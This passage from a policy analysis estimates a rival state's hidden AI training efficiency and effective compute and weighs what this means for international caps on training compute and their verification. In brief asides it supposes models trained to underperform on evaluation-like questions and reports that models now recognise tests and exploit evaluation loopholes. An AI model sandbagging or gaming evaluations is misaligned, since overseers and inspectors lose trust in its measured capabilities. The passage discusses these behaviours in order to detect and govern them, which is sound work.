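These hacking results were preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone. They still show why one benchmark cannot give a general multiplier. An analyst would judge K3 very efficient from the coding results and much less efficient from the hacking results, even though its training compute is the same. Such results also go out of date quickly. By November, Colville reported that a Moonshot model was within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark.

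The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a multiplier calculated from a Chinese model's score would partly measure distillation. Part of the committee's evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

### What tests of released models miss

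A rival may not have released its best model. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and set no release date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the proofs have computer-checkable versions, but independent mathematicians had not yet confirmed the results as a whole. If the main results hold up, an outsider who tested only OpenAI's public models that week would have underestimated the company.

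Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI disclosed how many problems it tried and estimated the compute used per result at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company withheld the model's name and the prompts. The compute estimate covers only running the model, and nobody can calculate an efficiency multiplier without the training compute.

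A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Training on material that resembles benchmarks raises its score, though private test questions reduce this effect. A state that wanted to hide its progress could instead train a model to do badly on questions that look like an evaluation. If the model's weights are open, an evaluator can check for this by training it further on similar tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, but there is little public evidence on how much this changes their capability scores.

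Closed frontier models of 2026 usually lack reliable public estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports Capabilities Index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but analysts cannot find m by dividing effective compute by training compute when the latter is unknown. They cannot safely assume that each new model took more compute than the last, as GPT-5 showed, and they cannot infer compute from the scores without already assuming a value for m.

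### Papers, patents, hiring and intelligence

Papers are the most detailed public evidence about a rival's methods because they can describe a technique precisely and report how much compute it saves in controlled runs. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work, and suggests doing the same for AI. But developers choose what to publish, and governments can restrict it. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai took down a public list of software weaknesses its GLM-5.3 model had found and announced that future findings would go through state databases.

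A research group that suddenly stops publishing may have joined a secret project, but it may also have started withholding results for commercial reasons or run out of good results.

Patents are weaker evidence than papers. Applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the frontier becomes about 15 times as efficient in that time. A developer also has little reason to patent a training method that competitors could copy without anyone noticing. Patents may show that a company once worked on an idea, but they rarely show whether it uses the idea in its best models.

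Hiring shows where a developer is putting its effort. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville cites Chinese press reports that AI companies have moved from building whole teams to filling specific gaps. Several job ads for designers of reinforcement learning tasks would suggest that a company is prioritizing post-training, but they could equally mean that it knows it is behind there.

Secret intelligence and interviews with former staff are the main ways to learn about a method a rival has never published. Scher lists intercepted communications, human sources, and financial records that reveal chip rentals or recruitment. Financial records are most useful for finding large projects. They would probably miss early research, because about half of the published innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that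 size.

The most valuable find would be a log of training runs. If it listed the compute and loss of each run, an analyst could draw the rival's scaling curve and compare it with the public one. Interviews are less precise, since most employees know only part of a recipe and may exaggerate the importance of their part. A source's knowledge can also be out of date within months of their leaving, and a source can pass on false information that the rival has planted.

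People easily read a secret advantage into weak evidence of this kind. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American claims about China's lead in AI rest on mistaking ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole field. A large research budget or a long list of patents should therefore raise the estimate of m only slightly unless there is also evidence of results.

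A rival's released models set a lower bound on its efficiency, because a developer that has reached a score with a given amount of compute can use the same recipe again. This bound applies at a similar scale and on similar tasks, after the analyst has allowed for noise and for any help from a stronger model. Released models don't set an upper bound, because the rival may have a better unreleased model and methods developed since its last release. Finding no trace of such methods lowers the analyst's upper bound only a little, since recipes leave few traces.

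## A worked bound on a rival's effective compute

Suppose outsiders estimate that a rival state's largest training run used 10^26 FLOP, and the rival has released no model from it. That would take 40,000 H100 chips about 72 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch's trend holds, about 30 models will be above that level by the start of 2027, so the rival's run is large but not exceptional. To bound the run's effective compute, an analyst needs a range for the efficiency multiplier m.

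### Step 1: Choose the reference

The analyst can measure m against the public frontier. If the observer's own country has leading laboratories, the analyst can also measure it against their unpublished methods. The two figures are related by

m against own laboratories = m against the public frontier / own laboratories' lead over the public frontier

If the observer's laboratories are 2.5 times as efficient as the public frontier, a rival with m = 5 is twice as efficient as those laboratories. A rival with m = 1.5 has a hidden lead over the public frontier but is only 0.6 times as efficient as the observer's laboratories.

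The steps below use the public frontier on the date of the run as the reference, because it is better than the observer's own methods for estimating what the rival can build. It is also easier to use, since a government may know little more about its own companies' methods than the public does. The observer's own methods are the better reference for judging who is ahead.

Even this reference involves some guesswork at 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best-documented open models, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so an analyst who uses its recipe as the reference has to extrapolate by a factor of nearly 30 in compute.

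### Step 2: Set a floor

A competent rival can read the same papers and download the same models as everyone else, which would give it m = 1. But it may carry out the published methods badly, especially in its first very large run.

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer, which gives an idea of how badly a rival might use its compute. If the spread is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 10th percentile gets 6.4 times less from its compute than the developer's median model. That is too pessimistic as a floor, because some of the models were built for special purposes and some of the compute figures are wrong. A programme can also compare its smaller runs with published results before starting the big one, and would probably notice a very large shortfall.

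A floor of m = 0.3 seems reasonable, which puts the lower bound on effective compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rival could do worse, but an analyst should not assume that it will.

### Step 3: Convert a lead into a multiplier

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year and the rival is L years ahead of the public frontier, then

m = r^L

Here L stands for the lead in years, not for loss. The table gives m for four yearly rates.

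| Yearly rate r | Basis for the rate | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | NanoGPT contest, spread over seven years | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pre-training to 2023 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess, all training compute | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | Top of Anson Ho's 80 per cent interval | 7.1 | 50 | 2,500 |

The results run from about 1.3 to 2,500, so effective compute would be between 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a similar spread of published rates, from 3 to 60 times a year. However, much of the table is implausible because a two-year lead is very hard to build.

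L is the time the public will need to reach the rival's present efficiency, which is usually much shorter than the time the rival keeps each method secret. If a programme does a fraction s of the useful research that the whole public field does, and keeps each method private for T years, the earlier formula for a settled lead, p^T, becomes r^(s × T). Therefore

L = s × T

A programme that does a tenth as much useful research as the public field and keeps its methods private for three years has a lead of only 0.3 years, or under four months. With the same secrecy, it would need to do about a sixth as much research as the field for L = 0.5, a third for L = 1, and two-thirds for L = 2. Barnett points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

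For a secret state programme, the evidence therefore supports the half-year column or a smaller lead. A one-year lead is plausible if the rival can draw on one of the world's leading commercial developers, whose methods may stay private for six months to a year. A two-year lead would require a secret effort nearly as large as the public field.

The row for r = 50 is also doubtful. It is close to the fastest estimates of catch-up progress, which a programme that is already ahead cannot expect to match. At that rate, a two-year lead would multiply effective compute by 2,500. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain in algorithmic efficiency of only 3,360-fold over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

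The slowest rate, 1.6 times a year, is probably too slow because the contest fixed the data and left out post-training. The most plausible multipliers are 1.7 and 3.2, for r = 3 and r = 10 at half a year. For a rival with a leading developer, the one-year multipliers of 3 and 10 are also plausible. The observational estimate for the most capable models, 6 times a year, falls between these two rates and gives multipliers of 2.4 at half a year and 6 at one year.

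Uncertainty about r also matters less when the lead is short. If r could be anything from 2 to 50, m ranges from 2 to 50 for a one-year lead, but only from 1.2 to 3.2 for a lead of 0.3 years. Better evidence about the size and secrecy of the rival's research effort would therefore narrow the range for m more than most new estimates of the yearly rate.

### Step 4: Allow for jumps and scale

The formula assumes that efficiency improves steadily. Gundlach and colleagues instead describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes in architecture. In their estimate, total efficiency grew by an average factor of 2.1 a year, but refinements that work equally well at every scale contributed a factor of only 1.09 a year.

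On those figures, a developer a year ahead in refinements alone would have had a multiplier of about 1.1. One that had kept the Transformer secret would have had a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, according to the revised version of the study. The formula gives 2.1 in both cases, which is far too high for the first developer and far too low for the second. The contrast would be somewhat weaker if the study had included better data and post-training, which also improve efficiency in years without a new architecture.

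A second problem is that some of the measured yearly progress comes from using the same methods with more compute each year. Transformers, for example, gained 63 per cent a year over LSTMs through added compute alone. An analyst who used 1.63 as r for a rival with Transformers would be counting a benefit of scale that public methods also get. The right r is the yearly saving in compute against current public methods at a fixed 10^26 FLOP, which nobody has measured.

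If the rival has a method that works better at large scale, an analyst relying on evidence from its smaller models could make the opposite error and underestimate the effective compute of its largest run. For example, the hypothetical secret architecture in the section on retraining experiments had a multiplier of 6 at 10^24 FLOP and 36 at 10^26.

Past rates may also become a poor guide if AI systems take over AI research. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho is sceptical that efficiency would then rise by five orders of magnitude in a year, but he puts the chance at about 15 per cent. A short lead would be worth far more at that rate. The range in the next step assumes that automation has not yet gone that far.

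### Step 5: Set a central range and a tail

The numbers in this step are judgements, and no published study gives them. They apply to a capable state programme that has not publicly shown a lead and cannot draw on a leading commercial developer.

| Part of the estimate | Multiplier m | Effective compute (FLOP) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.3 | 3 × 10^25 | Poor execution of published methods |
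| Central range, about 80 per cent likely if there is no new architecture | 0.5–5 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | Ordinary execution and a modest hidden lead |
| Tail, about 5 per cent likely | 20–100 or more | 2 × 10^27 to 10^28 or more | An unknown change of architecture |

The bottom of the central range corresponds to a rival that has no methods of its own and wastes half of its compute. The middle, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.6, close to what a programme doing 10 per cent as much research as the public field would gain from three years of secrecy at r = 6. The top is what a programme doing 30 per cent as much would gain under the same conditions.

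Other evidence also supports a central range that tops out at about 5. A handful of unpublished refinements of ordinary size would together multiply effective compute by roughly 1.5 to 4, after allowing for overlap, and capable developers seem to differ severalfold in algorithmic efficiency at any given time. For a rival with a leading commercial developer, a central range of 1.5 to 10 would be more suitable.

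A rough calculation gives the chance of an unknown architecture. Three changes between 2012 and 2024 were large enough to count as jumps: the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models. That is one every four years across the whole field. If the rival does a tenth as much useful research and can keep a discovery private for three years, the chance that it holds such a secret at any moment is about

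0.25 × 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 per cent

However, only the Transformer gave a gain in the tens, and counting it alone reduces the chance to 2.5 per cent. Five per cent lies between the two estimates. Three events are a very small sample, and the rate of discovery may not be proportional to effort. A small group that tries unusual ideas could do better than its share of research suggests, and a very strange idea could stay secret for longer than three years.

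The Transformer is also a guide to how large such a gain could be. Sanderson and colleagues estimated its advantage at 20 to 50 times with about 10^19 FLOP, compared with 77 times in the retraining study. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers at 352 times at 2023 compute levels, but a developer would have had to keep the Transformer secret for six years to benefit from a gain that large. All these estimates compare the Transformer with a much older type of network. The gain from a successor to the Transformer might be smaller, but it could also be more than 100 times.

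The tail needs its own line because averaging it with the central range would be misleading. A 5 per cent chance of a 50-fold multiplier adds 2.5 to the average, while the ordinary case, where m is about 1.6, adds about 1.5. The resulting average of about 4 would overstate most rivals' efficiency and badly understate that of a rival with a new architecture.

### Step 6: Update the range with a tested model

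Now suppose the rival releases another model, trained with methods similar to those behind the secret run. An analyst tests it and finds a multiplier of m₁. The new estimate should be an average of this result and the original estimate m₀ on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on whichever is more precise:

ln m = (w₀ × ln m₀ + w₁ × ln m₁) / (w₀ + w₁)

Each weight is 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The central range has m₀ = 1.6 and σ₀ = 0.90. For a single model, σ₁ is 1.45, which corresponds to the 4.3-fold error calculated earlier.

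| Test result | Best estimate of m | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1.6 | 0.5–5 |
| One model, m₁ = 1 | 1.4 | 0.5–3.7 |
| One model, m₁ = 4 | 2.0 | 0.8–5.4 |
| Four independent models, average m₁ = 1 | 1.2 | 0.6–2.5 |
| Four independent models, average m₁ = 4 | 2.8 | 1.3–5.7 |

Testing one model narrows the range from a factor of 10 to about 7. Testing four narrows it to a little over 4 if the models' errors are independent. A broader test with private questions could help as much as testing four models if it halved σ₁.

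Errors in the tested model's compute matter less. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training AI models, gives a typical error of 5 to 15 per cent where the number of training operations is known, and 60 to 80 per cent where it must be inferred from the parameter count alone. Adding a 70 per cent error to the noise from a single model raises the uncertainty from a factor of 4.3 to about 4.7.

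The updated ranges leave out the tail, in which the rival has a new architecture. An ordinary test result does not rule this out, because the rival could use the architecture only in the secret run. If one model had a measured multiplier of 40, the chance of a new architecture would rise from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent, but an unusually good conventional model or an error in the test would still be more likely. If the rival had released the weights, the analyst could inspect the architecture directly.

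### What a tenfold multiplier is worth

A rival with m = 10 and 10^26 FLOP has the same effective compute as a user of public methods with 10^27 FLOP. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports, a tenfold increase would take about 1.4 years. A multiplier of 5, at the top of the central range, equals one year of that growth.

According to the MMLU-Pro regression, a tenfold multiplier would raise a score from 50 to about 69 per cent, or to about 61 per cent if the regression covers only large models from major developers. The gain also depends on the starting score. With the larger of the two slopes, a model that scores 85 per cent would rise only to about 93 per cent.

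Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year over that time, as assumed earlier, a tenfold increase corresponds to 9 to 10 points, slightly more than the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Such an advantage matters in a close competition, but at the same 30-fold growth, the public field would produce equally good models after about eight months.

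### Why theory gives no useful upper limit

No known theory provides a proven maximum to replace the open end of the tail. Scaling laws only summarise the results of existing methods, and a new method can have different constants. The irreducible loss L₀ limits how well a model can predict a given collection of text, but not how little compute it needs to do so.

Physics limits how many operations a chip can perform with a given amount of energy. This limit applies to training compute, which the analyst has already estimated at 10^26 FLOP. To limit m, a theory would have to give the smallest number of operations any method would need to learn a particular ability, and nobody has derived such a number for the broad abilities of language models.

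The human brain is a rough comparison, because it learns from far less text than a language model. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that training efficiency could improve by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude. About five of these would come from matching the brain and the other 4 to 10 from improving on it, since evolution and biology restrict how brains can learn. Applied to the rival's run, the estimate would allow effective compute of between 10^35 and 10^41 FLOP, which is useless as a bound. The estimate may describe where efficiency could eventually end up, but the rival's present methods depend on what it has discovered so far. The upper end therefore has to come from the evidence about research effort, secrecy and past jumps.

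### Testing whether efficiency is the largest unknown

Efficiency is the larger of the two unknowns in effective compute only if the analyst knows training compute fairly well. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its compute estimates "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges now correspond to 90 per cent confidence intervals.

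Comparing m with the compute estimates requires converting its central range to a 90 per cent interval too, which spans a factor of 4.4 in either direction around 1.6. This interval is wider than that of a "Confident" compute estimate but much narrower than that of a "Likely" one. The variances of independent errors in compute and efficiency add on a logarithmic scale, so we can calculate how much of the total uncertainty comes from efficiency.

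| Quality of the compute estimate | Error in either direction | Share from efficiency, central range only | Share from efficiency, with the 5 per cent tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 64% | 75% |
| Likely | 10 times | 29% | 40% |
| Speculative | 30 times | 16% | 24% |

If the estimate of 10^26 FLOP is rated "Confident", efficiency is the largest unknown. Effective compute then has a 90 per cent range of about 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, excluding the tail. If the estimate is only "Likely", training compute is the larger unknown, even with the tail included. Excluding the tail, the two are equally uncertain when training compute is known to within a factor of 4.4.

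Tadepalli reached a related result when he simulated whether AI research could keep speeding up without more chips or researchers. He found that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. This confirms that the rate is hard to estimate, but his inputs did not include error in a rival's compute, so his result does not settle the comparison here.

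The claim is most likely to fail when a rival hides its compute. Epoch AI's confidence levels describe models that developers have announced, often with some technical detail. An analyst studying a hidden cluster may not know how many chips it has or how long they have run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) notes that energy readings bound the amount of computation only weakly when an operator is trying to deceive the observer. An estimate of 10^26 FLOP for such a site could easily fall into Epoch's "Speculative" level.

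The claim can also fail for well-known commercial models. If a company publishes neither a model's size nor its training data, outsiders may have at best a "Likely" estimate of its training compute. When they can test the model, though, the split between compute and efficiency matters less, because they can infer effective compute directly from performance. An analyst who overestimates C will then underestimate m by the same factor, and the two errors cancel.

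Efficiency is a smaller unknown if the rival clearly depends on public methods, for example because it adapts open models and has few researchers of its own. The lead L is then close to zero, and only the quality of execution remains uncertain.

Effective compute only partly determines what a rival can do with a model. A state with many chips can let the model reason for longer and run more copies of it. If the observer is worried about what the rival's whole AI programme can accomplish, uncertainty about the compute available for running models could be larger than uncertainty about training efficiency.

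## What hidden efficiency means for limits on training compute

Governments limit training compute because they can't limit capability directly, but rising efficiency weakens the link between the two. Existing rules set thresholds above which developers take on extra duties but may still train. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Some proposed international agreements would instead set a cap, prohibiting any training run above a stated amount. A cap is harder to make effective than a threshold because it is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built at all.

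### How fast a cap loses force

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at C₀. If public efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, and the most efficient developer has a hidden multiplier m over the public frontier, then holding capability fixed requires

cap after t years = C₀ / (m × r^t)

The table applies this to a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Its last row uses m = 5, the top of the central range for a state programme without a leading commercial developer.

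| Time since the cap took effect | Cap at r = 3 (FLOP) | Cap at r = 6 (FLOP) | Cap at r = 10 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 3 years, with a hidden multiplier of 5 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Three years later, reaching the same capability in the same time would take about 1,070 chips if algorithmic efficiency triples each year (r = 3), or 29 chips if it grows tenfold each year (r = 10). Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a site with 29,000 chips, but 29 chips would be much harder to find because they fit in four ordinary servers.

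The right value of r depends on what the cap is for. If the agreement aims to hold capability at a level some model has already reached, the faster catch-up rates apply. If it aims to prevent a capability that no model has yet, the slower rate of frontier progress is more suitable.

Cheaper hardware lets more people afford to train a given model, although the number of operations the model needs stays the same. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a rate of improvement in computation per dollar of 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the cost of the same capability falls after three years to about $1.2 million if algorithmic efficiency triples each year (r = 3), and to about $32,000 if it improves tenfold each year (r = 10).

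A state that cares only about having the best models has less reason to worry. The same report describes a "performance effect", in which developers with the most compute still get the most capable models if everyone can use the new methods. An agreement about relative position could therefore leave its limit unchanged for some time, unlike an agreement to keep a particular capability, such as help with building weapons, out of everyone's hands.

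### Ways to compensate, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. To allow for a hidden multiplier of 5, negotiators would set the cap at 2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. To allow for a secret architecture that multiplies efficiency by 50, they would set it at 2 × 10^24, which would forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-V3. The lower cap would also block harmless models that the original cap would have allowed. Algorithmic progress then uses up the margin. If no rival has a hidden lead, a margin of 5 lasts about 18 months at r = 3 and about eight months at r = 10. If a rival already has a lead of 5, the margin gives no protection against later progress.

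A schedule of falling caps can offset algorithmic progress, but negotiators have to estimate r, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, in advance. If they assume 3 and the true rate is 10, the cap is 37 times too high after three years. If they assume 10 and the true rate is 3, it is 37 times too low. They could revise the cap each year using tests of declared models, but every revision would reopen the negotiation. As the cap falls, inspectors would also have to cover smaller clusters, including those of universities and ordinary businesses.

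Adding capability tests to the cap would catch some of the models that stay under it because they were trained efficiently. EU law already allows something similar. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that regulators can also classify a model as high-impact on the basis of "indicators and benchmarks", even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

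Tests have become less reliable, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Tests of a finished model may also come too late. Barnett argues that nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone, because ordinary training creates many copies on many chips. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this problem, but only for runs that developers declare.

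The remaining option is to limit research on better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is too pessimistic at the slower rates of progress, where a fivefold margin could last a year and a half. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the top of the range he cites, the same margin would last less than five months.

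Limits on research could keep a compute cap effective for much longer. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier research would reduce worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If the logarithm of efficiency grows in proportion to effort, a reduction to 10 per cent would lower a yearly efficiency gain of 3 times to 1.12 times, and a gain of 10 times to 1.26 times. To offset three years of these slower gains, the cap of 10^26 FLOP would need to fall only to between 5 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25.

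But such a ban would also let a secret programme's lead keep growing, because the public field would no longer rediscover its methods. If the programme did a tenth as much research as the public field did when efficiency was improving sixfold a year, it would be 1.7 times as efficient as the frozen public frontier after three years and 6 times as efficient after ten. A ban would therefore slow the rate at which efficiency gains weaken the compute cap, but it would make each undetected violation more valuable to the violator.

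### What the verification plans assume

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) assumes threefold yearly algorithmic progress and concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either grow or be large from the start. It also says that verification should make violations harder by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Threefold yearly progress would cancel a 100-fold delay in about four years, and tenfold yearly progress would cancel it in two. The report lists algorithmic progress as a core difficulty of verification and warns that automated AI research could speed up that progress.

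*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer could in principle verify compliance, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Many of the technical parts do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

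Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips and algorithms improve, though they do not rely on a particular rate of progress. They judge that states probably cannot enforce a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to watch the most advanced models, learn what they can do, and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. If that took longer than expected, states could slow the growth of effective compute with rules on chip manufacturing and perhaps on experiments that use a lot of compute, though Baker and colleagues describe this option as costly.

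The six layers cover projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. In the calculation above, a run that needs 1,070 chips after three years is at the lower edge of that scope, and one that needs 29 is far outside it. Baker and colleagues also want the definition of "large-scale" to follow the best chips of the day, so the amount of computation that counts as large-scale would rise over time, while a cap meant to prevent a fixed capability would have to fall. Their system therefore suits an agreement about each year's most advanced models better than a permanent ban on a particular capability.

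In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and grades how reversible each one is. He considers a failure of chip monitoring recoverable, but algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no control on compute could work.

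Barnett finds no clear sign by which governments could tell that they were about to pass a point of no return. He therefore advises them to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report capabilities, and pursuing diplomacy, above all between the US and China. None of these measures restricts research now, although he rates algorithmic progress as one of the hardest developments to undo. They would preserve the option of a cap on training compute, but the cap would start from whatever efficiency the field had reached by then. The lack of a warning sign is a good reason to take light precautions early, but a weaker reason to take burdensome ones, because it would apply equally at any date.

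### How inspectors could look for new methods

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research but does not settle which research an agreement should prohibit.

| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
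| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what models are used for |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Security for algorithms, data and model weights |

Some of these measures have close precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

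Reviewing training code is the mechanism most directly relevant to hidden efficiency. Before training on a monitored cluster, a developer would submit all the code for the run. Inspectors, probably using automated tools, would check whether every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. To protect the developer's secrets, the tools could report only whether the code complied.

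Scher reasons that people in a secret programme may discover a method on a small hidden cluster but will want a large one to exploit it, and that inspectors will probably know about the largest clusters. The results on scale-dependent methods strengthen this argument. The hypothetical secret architecture described earlier had a multiplier of 36 at 10^26 FLOP but only 2.4 at 10^23. If code review kept it off the large clusters, a violator with a hidden cluster capable of 10^23 FLOP would get only the smaller multiplier. Code review is much less effective against an ordinary refinement, which saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one.

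Scher acknowledges that the review cannot stop a state from developing methods in a secret data centre and using them there. He adds that any automated code review must use an AI system that is competent and hard to fool, and that outsiders must be able to confirm that the review happens every time. Inspectors would also need a list of known methods for comparison. Leading developers already have unpublished methods, so they would have to disclose them to the inspectors, stop using them, or accept that some would look like violations.

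Training data would need a separate check. In the experiments with public datasets and recipes, better data saved more compute than better recipes, so inspectors who review only code could miss the larger source of gains. Scher suggests that inspectors log the data and look for prohibited kinds, such as synthetic text. He expects it will be hard to define in an agreement what counts as an improvement. Methods for proving which data trained a model also need further development.

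The other mechanism aimed at hidden efficiency is testing models for unexplained capability gains. If an agreement freezes both compute and research, new models should be no better than old ones. Inspectors would test each new model, and a clear improvement would suggest that the developer had used more compute, better data or a better method than it declared. Inspectors would not need to observe training, so testing could work where a state refuses them access to its data centres.

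Scher acknowledges that inspectors cannot test a model they do not know about, and that models increasingly recognise tests. He also notes that researchers cannot reliably predict capability from training inputs, so inspectors may not know which gains need explaining. He concludes that a test result can justify only further investigation. Measurement noise supports this conclusion, because one model's score gives its developer's efficiency only to within a factor of about four in either direction. A hidden fivefold gain could easily pass as ordinary variation. Repeated tests of similar models from one developer would probably be more sensitive.

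### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor guide to risk and that fixed thresholds will probably fail. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters, and Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. She attributes such results to better data and training methods. She also notes that a model can improve by using more compute when it answers questions, and a training threshold does not cover that compute.

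She adds that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at a given scale. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold. Developers have since passed it many times, so the complaint that it applied to no deployed model is out of date, but the number still has no justification.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" because it correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can verify it without seeing the model's design. With a given method, reducing compute makes the model worse. A regulator can therefore use a threshold to pick out a few models for close examination, and base any burdensome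 requirements on the results. They say effective compute would track risk better but is much harder to measure.

They also point out that rising efficiency does not always call for a lower threshold. It makes models below the existing threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But there are also reasons to raise it, since greater efficiency lets smaller organisations reach it and experience may show that models just above it are harmless.

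Both sides want thresholds that change. Hooker proposes one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk measures. Such a threshold would keep regulators focused on the leading models, but it would not hold capability fixed, because it would rise if developers trained larger models.

One part of the defence is now weaker. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Since then developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so a threshold that excludes it would miss a growing share of compute and capability.

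*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance. It adds that developers can now get capable models by building on existing ones.

Heim and Koessler have the better case on domestic regulation. Companies announce their products, so a regulator can test a surprisingly good model that fell below the threshold and then adjust the threshold. Their defence of compute thresholds does not work for a cap between rival states, because a secret model that stays below the limit is never examined closely, and nobody learns that the limit was too high. They also describe efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention, which matters when a court assigns blame but does not affect how dangerous the model is.

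### Objections to policing research

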